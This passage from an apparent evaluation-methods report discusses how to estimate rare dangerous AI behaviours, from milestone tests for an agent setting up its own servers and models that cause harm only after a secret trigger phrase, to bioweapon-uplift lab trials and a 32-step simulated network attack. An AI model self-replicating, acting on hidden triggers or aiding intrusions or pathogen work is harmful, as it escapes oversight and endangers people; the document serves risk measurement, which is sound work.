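RARETRAP's estimates apply to an unusual set of prompts. It makes each prompt by turning a random point into a string of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small language model, so the prompts needn't resemble anything a user would write. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to make the prompts, the estimate for the same behaviour changed by a factor of up to about 60. They present their figures as a common yardstick for comparing models, "not estimates of deployment prevalence". The method needs only prompts and answers, so outside evaluators can use it on a commercial model.

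RARETRAP has so far measured only answers that are far too long or repetitive, which waste computing time. These behaviours vary by degree, so the search can progress from answers of 2,000 tokens to answers of 6,000. For a dangerous action, the evaluator needs a severity score that also varies by degree. If a model causes harm only after a secret phrase, prompts without the phrase may all get the same low score, and choosing the top 10% then brings the search no closer to finding the phrase.

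### Milestones for tasks a model rarely completes

Some dangerous tasks have natural steps. An AI agent that tries to set up its own servers must complete several stages in order, and a weak model may almost never reach the end. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed dividing such tasks into milestones. Testers run the agent a few times at each milestone, starting it as though it had completed all the earlier ones, and then multiply the success rates. If an agent passes each of four milestones 30% of the time, the estimate for the whole task is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Ten runs per milestone can give a rough figure, whereas 40 runs of the whole task would most likely produce no successes.

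Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, in which a human expert guides the agent and the result serves as an estimate of what the agent could do alone. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found that both methods reduce the variance of the estimate compared with ordinary sampling but introduce bias. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Højmark and colleagues recommend that later work draw on the established literature on estimation by random sampling, which is also the source of importance sampling and nested events.

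Multiplying milestone success rates can give an estimate that is too low or too high. If the agent finds a route that skips the hardest milestone, the product is too low. If the testers' prepared state is tidier than the one the agent would have left for itself, the product may be too high. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a third problem. In each attempt at a task with two milestones, the agent either passes both, with probability r, or fails both. Testing each milestone separately gives a success rate of r, so the product is r², but the true chance of completing the task is r. If r is 10%, the estimate is 1%, which is ten times too low.

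When the agent fails every run at every milestone, the product of the estimated success rates is zero, and the evaluator has to use an upper bound instead. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider four milestones with ten failed runs at each. If all four have the same success rate, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on that rate of about 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. An agent with that rate would pass all four milestones with a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Forty failed runs of the whole task would instead put the bound on its success rate at 8.8%. Both records contain only 40 failures, so the nearly 1,500-fold difference comes from the assumption that the four rates multiply.

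In real use, an agent may keep trying, and the bound then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. Such a run could begin at 166 points in 169 attempts at single milestones, so the bound is 166 × 0.006%, or about 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and the bound is about 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven. With the same test results, the bound therefore stays below 1% for 169 attempts if the agent loses its progress, but for only ten if it keeps it. An agent that saves its work to files is closer to the second case.

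To cover ten times as many attempts, an evaluator needs about 1.8 times as many test runs if failure erases all progress, but ten times as many if it erases none.

These bounds apply to an agent that can't skip milestones and whose chance of success at each milestone is never higher in real use than from the prepared state, whatever it has done before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the second condition the transport assumption and note that the test doesn't check it. An agent that learns from its failed attempts could violate that assumption.

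### The two examples with better tail estimates

In example A, with m = 5,000, the pooling formula gives 71% of the weight to the family's record and 29% to the 2,000 runs of the new model. If importance sampling made those runs as informative as 20,000 to 40,000 ordinary ones, the weight on the family's record would fall to between 11% and 20%. The estimate would then depend much less on the assumption that the new model resembles the rest of its family.

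But that saving applies only to repeated answers to the same prompts. As with replayed conversations, the estimate should also get less weight the more the test prompts differ from real ones.

In example B, a better tail estimate for the uses the benchmark covers would lower the overall bound of 0.806% only slightly, as extra benchmark runs do. Even a precise tail estimate describes only the distribution the evaluator sampled, and the benchmark contains none of the other 40% of uses.

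Counting failures in a random sample of the untested uses would help far more. If the evaluator could draw 1,500 such cases and saw no failure, they could use the 3/n rule to replace the experts' 2% ceiling with 0.2%. The bound for all uses would fall to 0.006% + 0.4 × 0.2%, or about 0.086%, with at least 90% confidence and no need to trust the experts.

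## Can coarse evidence about real-world harm be joined to benchmark scores?

In example B, an evaluator could replace the experts' ceiling by sampling the untested uses. This is impossible for the gravest harms, because nobody can draw a random sample of people who try to make a weapon with a model's help. The closest evidence comes from laboratory trials and simulated attacks. It is coarse because a single attempt can take weeks or a lot of computation. It also measures something different from a benchmark, such as how many people finish an experiment rather than how many questions are answered correctly. The four positions all compare or combine rates of the same event, so an evaluator who wants to use both kinds of evidence must first work out how the two are related.

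### A virology test and a laboratory trial

SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks what went wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), virologists answered 22.1% of the questions in their own fields correctly, and the leading model answered 43.8%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models scored 55% to 61% and that the test has 322 questions. If the 43.8% is based on all 322 questions, its 95% interval is roughly 38% to 49%, well above the virologists' average.

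VCT scores can come from different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts with a 279-question version, leaves out the 172 questions that require images, and warns that its results don't apply to the complete test. A score of 60% on the remaining 107 questions would have an interval of about 50% to 69%. The report also describes the test as a measure of risky knowledge, which falls short of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

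For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modeled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters for dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

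The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The exact 95% intervals are 1.4% to 12.8% and 2.2% to 14.7%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models making success much rarer or more than twice as common.

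Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the success rate they saw without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that models had no effect.

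There were some signs that the models helped. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks by fitting a hierarchical model. The pooled ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence and 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for a typical task of this kind.

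Pooling thus raised the ratio from below 1 to above 1, because the group with models did better at most of the separate tasks. But that group did no better at finishing the DNA assembly, which is required to complete the sequence. If models help with the easier tasks but not with the hardest one, an average over tasks overstates their effect on the whole sequence.

### Why a high score and a null result can both be right

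Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also tested beginners, but on biology problems solvable at a computer. The study had 57 participants and eight sets of problems, including the VCT. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of this interval is just above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task (0.74 to 2.62).

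The two intervals would conflict in Kyburg and Teng's sense if they described the same quantity, but one is for accuracy on questions and the other is for success at experiments. A fourfold increase was also impossible for the laboratory task of growing cells, because 55.3% of the people without models succeeded at it, so the ratio could not exceed 1.8.

People who use a model don't get the full benefit of its knowledge in the laboratory. Beginners using models scored 28% on the VCT, while the leading model alone scored 43.8%, and Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat people who were using models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, and those who used models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone may teach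 sterile technique better than reading text does, and that beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong.

The answers were often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and chats to see where the DNA assembly failed. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Twelve of them succeeded, which suggested that most failed for lack of manual skill. But many had requested several fragments of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual part may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

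If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been better at lab work. Still, better advice could matter a good deal, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

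Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a stronger claim in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is weak protection. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is relevant evidence but cannot replace a trial. In the actual trial, more than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the core sequence, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

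A laboratory result can also be better than the test score, so evaluators can't assume that benchmark scores always overstate real-world performance. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. All three physical experiments succeeded, a higher success rate than in simulation. This is probably because the researchers showed the model its error messages until the program ran, while in simulation the model didn't always check its own work. The size of the gap is very uncertain, since three successes out of three have an exact interval of 29% to 100%.

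The trial is also becoming outdated, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares it with earlier laboratory studies, which had 8 and 10 participants.

### What the four positions would report

Suppose an evaluator wants the probability that a beginner with a mid-2025 model completes the core sequence under the trial's conditions. Kyburg and Teng would ignore the VCT score, because it describes a class of answers to virology questions, which does not include a beginner at a laboratory bench. The beginner does belong to two classes in the trial: the people with models, and all 153 participants. Nine of the 153 succeeded, which gives an interval of 2.7% to 10.9%. This interval lies inside the one for people with models, 1.4% to 12.8%, so Kyburg and Teng would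 use it under their precision rule.

It also lies inside the interval for people without models, so the evaluator would report 2.7% to 10.9% for both groups and conclude that access to a model makes no difference to the estimate. But the trial was meant to test whether access matters, and it was too small to settle that.

Thorn's subset counts would give about 5.9%, the rate among all participants, for much the same reason. Pooling the two groups gives between 5.2% and 5.9%, depending on how much the evaluator expects models to matter. An evaluator reporting an upper bound would give 12.8%, the top of the interval for people with models.

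Of the four, pooling accommodates the VCT score most naturally. If several generations of AI models each had a score and a laboratory trial, a hierarchical model could estimate how laboratory success changes with the score and how far individual generations depart from that trend. A trial of only one generation isn't enough to estimate either. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year to help validate the benchmarks. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark.

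A 2026 model may give better advice, so the trial's 12.8% is not an upper bound for it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A coverage bound would need a ceiling for newer models, which in practice would have to come from experts.

### Short hacking tasks and a 32-step attack

In computer security, the coarse evidence at least comes from testing the model itself, rather than a beginner using it. Most security benchmarks consist of short puzzles, but the UK AI Security Institute has also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models can attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one of these ranges, The Last Ones, in which an agent has to steal data from a protected database inside a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, and a single run can use up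 to 100 million tokens.

The first version of a model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the second finished it in 6 of 10. The exact 95% intervals for their success rates are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. If the versions were equally good, the nine successes would be split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. The results are much better evidence that both versions can finish the attack than that the second is better at it.

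A score on short tasks predicts such a result poorly even when the score is precise. Imagine that a model solves 950 of 1,000 short tasks, so that its success rate has an interval of about 93.5% to 96.3%. If the attack consisted of 32 independent steps of the same difficulty, the chance of finishing it would be the success rate to the power of 32:

0.935^32 ≈ 12% and 0.963^32 ≈ 30%

An uncertainty of less than three percentage points has grown to 18 points. On the same assumptions, success per step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% for success on the range to rise from 30% to 60%, and few benchmarks could detect such a small change. The real relation between success per step and success on the range is even looser, because an agent can retry a failed step, and one hard step can stop it however well it does on the other 31.

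Kyburg and Teng would use the newer version's own interval, 26% to 88%. The two versions together finished 9 of 20 attempts, which gives an interval of 23% to 68%. The two intervals conflict, so the specificity rule applies. Pooling would lower the estimate from 60% towards 45%, which makes little sense if developers release new versions because they are better. The upper bound of 88% is hardly useful, because the evaluator already knows that the model can finish the attack. The evaluator still doesn't know how often the attack would work against a real company, whose staff may notice the intruder, or how many people would try it.

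### Experts who turn scores into risk

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to supply the missing link between short tasks and attacks. They began with a risk model, which divides a harmful scenario into steps and gives each step a number. In theirs, a criminal group uses targeted emails to get into a large company, installs malware and steals data or money. The expected yearly damage is

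groups × attempts per group × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × damage per success

where p₁ is the chance of getting in, p₂ the chance that the malware works and p₃ the chance that the group then achieves its aim. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

The study dealt only with p₂, which professional forecasters had put at 25% for a group without a language model. In a two-hour online workshop, the experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Times for the five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated p₂ assuming that task was the hardest the group's model could solve. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it for five minutes and then revised it.

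Their estimates of p₂ were 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. An increase in p₂ from 25% to 33% would raise the expected damage by about a third if nothing else changed. If a model raised all three chances by a third, the expected damage would be 2.4 times as high, not counting any criminals attracted by the easier work.

The experts worked in two separate groups, and the published estimates show the effect of the discussion. These are the answers for a task that took the fastest human team about four hours.

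| Group | First estimates of p₂ | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A came to think that a model able to do this would transform a criminal group with limited skills. Group B thought isolated puzzles have little to do with the messy work of real malware. Five estimates clustered around two arguments contain less information than five independent ones. An evaluator who saw only group B would have mistaken its agreement for precision.

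Several participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with every task, since the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues conclude that adding more tasks like these won't help, because participants disagree about what the tasks mean.

SaferAI, where Murray works, has since extended the approach. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate each number in a risk model at five levels of benchmark performance. They work in two rounds and give an interval along with each best guess. They also work over a longer period, which fixes the workshop's problem of rushed estimates. But a model may contain tens of such numbers, and if its experts share a mistaken view of what a benchmark means, that mistake will affect many of them.

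Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked directly about the final harm. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

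The two figures fit together only if the experts thought that such a model was unlikely to exist in time. If q is the probability that it would and x the risk if it wouldn't, then

0.3% = 1.5% × q + x × (1 − q)

and q can be at most 20%. (Medians of a group needn't obey this equation exactly, but it gives the right idea.) Most participants did expect to wait until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises the survey, OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

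### How accurate are the experts?

The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check predictions of this kind. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how many participants would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The 77 included experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

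| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups were small and none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. The overall forecast of 27% is more than twice the upper end of the trial's interval for people with access to models.

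Experts thus underestimated how quickly models would improve on the VCT and overestimated how much models would help beginners in the laboratory. Because these errors are in opposite directions, an evaluator can't correct for both by multiplying every expert estimate by the same factor.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that leads to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. These quartiles differ by a factor of 200, the same as the gap between the benchmark's bound and the experts' ceiling in example B.

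That median is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey. Experts in that survey put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the best virology team, and a model had done so by the time of the second survey. The second survey also asked about a slightly broader event, which should have raised the estimate. The discrepancy might be explained in part by the different respondents, or by the safeguards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had strengthened in the meantime. People may also overstate how much a hypothetical test result would change their minds. If so, the conditional estimates are an unreliable way to turn benchmark scores into risk.

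Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results of the trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also became more alike, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

No one can check the risk estimates directly in a useful time. By the 3/n rule, it would take 200 years without such an outbreak to rule out a yearly risk of 1.5%, and 1,000 years to rule out 0.3%. The best substitute is to check the forecasts of the trial, but even those covered events with probabilities of several per cent. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far below the rest, so accuracy on the trial did little to settle the outbreak risk.

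### "Cannot rule out"

Developers have to decide on safeguards while this is unresolved. Until early 2025, they could treat a low benchmark score as a reason to rule out serious help from a model, because a model that knows much less than an expert probably can't guide a beginner through an expert's work. This argument didn't require a rate of harm, so developers didn't have to combine two unlike estimates. But the robot experiments in *ABC-Bench* suggest that the argument could fail, because a model can do better in practice than in a test when someone shows it its errors.

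A low score suggests that a model can't help much, but a high score doesn't establish that it can. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. OpenAI used the same wording, "cannot rule out", about GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

Anthropic has also used trials in which people plan an attack on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that help from Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53 and help from Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. According to Zhang and colleagues, such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The factors measure improvement in the quality of plans, and estimating a probability of harm from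 them takes the same kind of expert judgment as estimating one from a VCT score.

These decisions are closest to the fourth position. The developer doesn't blend the benchmark with the laboratory trial, and it puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. But "cannot rule out" comes without a number, a confidence level or a list of assumptions. The developer means that no bound it trusts is low enough, but doesn't say how low would be enough. One developer could use the phrase for a risk of 1% and another for a risk of one in a million, and nobody could later check whether either had judged well.

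The best defence of deciding this way is that trials take a long time. According to the METR post, four people worked on the laboratory trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Safeguards can also take months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to show danger may have none ready when it does. The post adds the condition that the developer must be able to tighten the safeguards after release. A developer can't rely on doing this once a model's weights are public, because it can't take them back.

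One criticism is that the finding soon becomes uninformative. Once models beat most experts on a benchmark, the developer can't use it to rule out danger for any later model either, so a slightly better model and a far more dangerous one will get the same verdict. Another criticism is that the finding may exaggerate the danger, since models helped beginners in the laboratory less than most forecasters had expected. Rodriguez and colleagues give a reason to put less weight on that laboratory result for newer models, but their recount doesn't show how much more a beginner could now achieve.

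A coarse estimate can still be good enough for a decision about safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that models let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk of a large epidemic was then 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. If the experts overestimated the risk tenfold, the safeguards would still prevent 85, which may well justify their cost.

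The same estimates could not show that a release is safe. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the yearly risk of such an outbreak between 0.005% and 1%. If a developer's limit were 0.1%, those forecasts would fall on both sides of it, and no improvement in the precision of a VCT score would change that.
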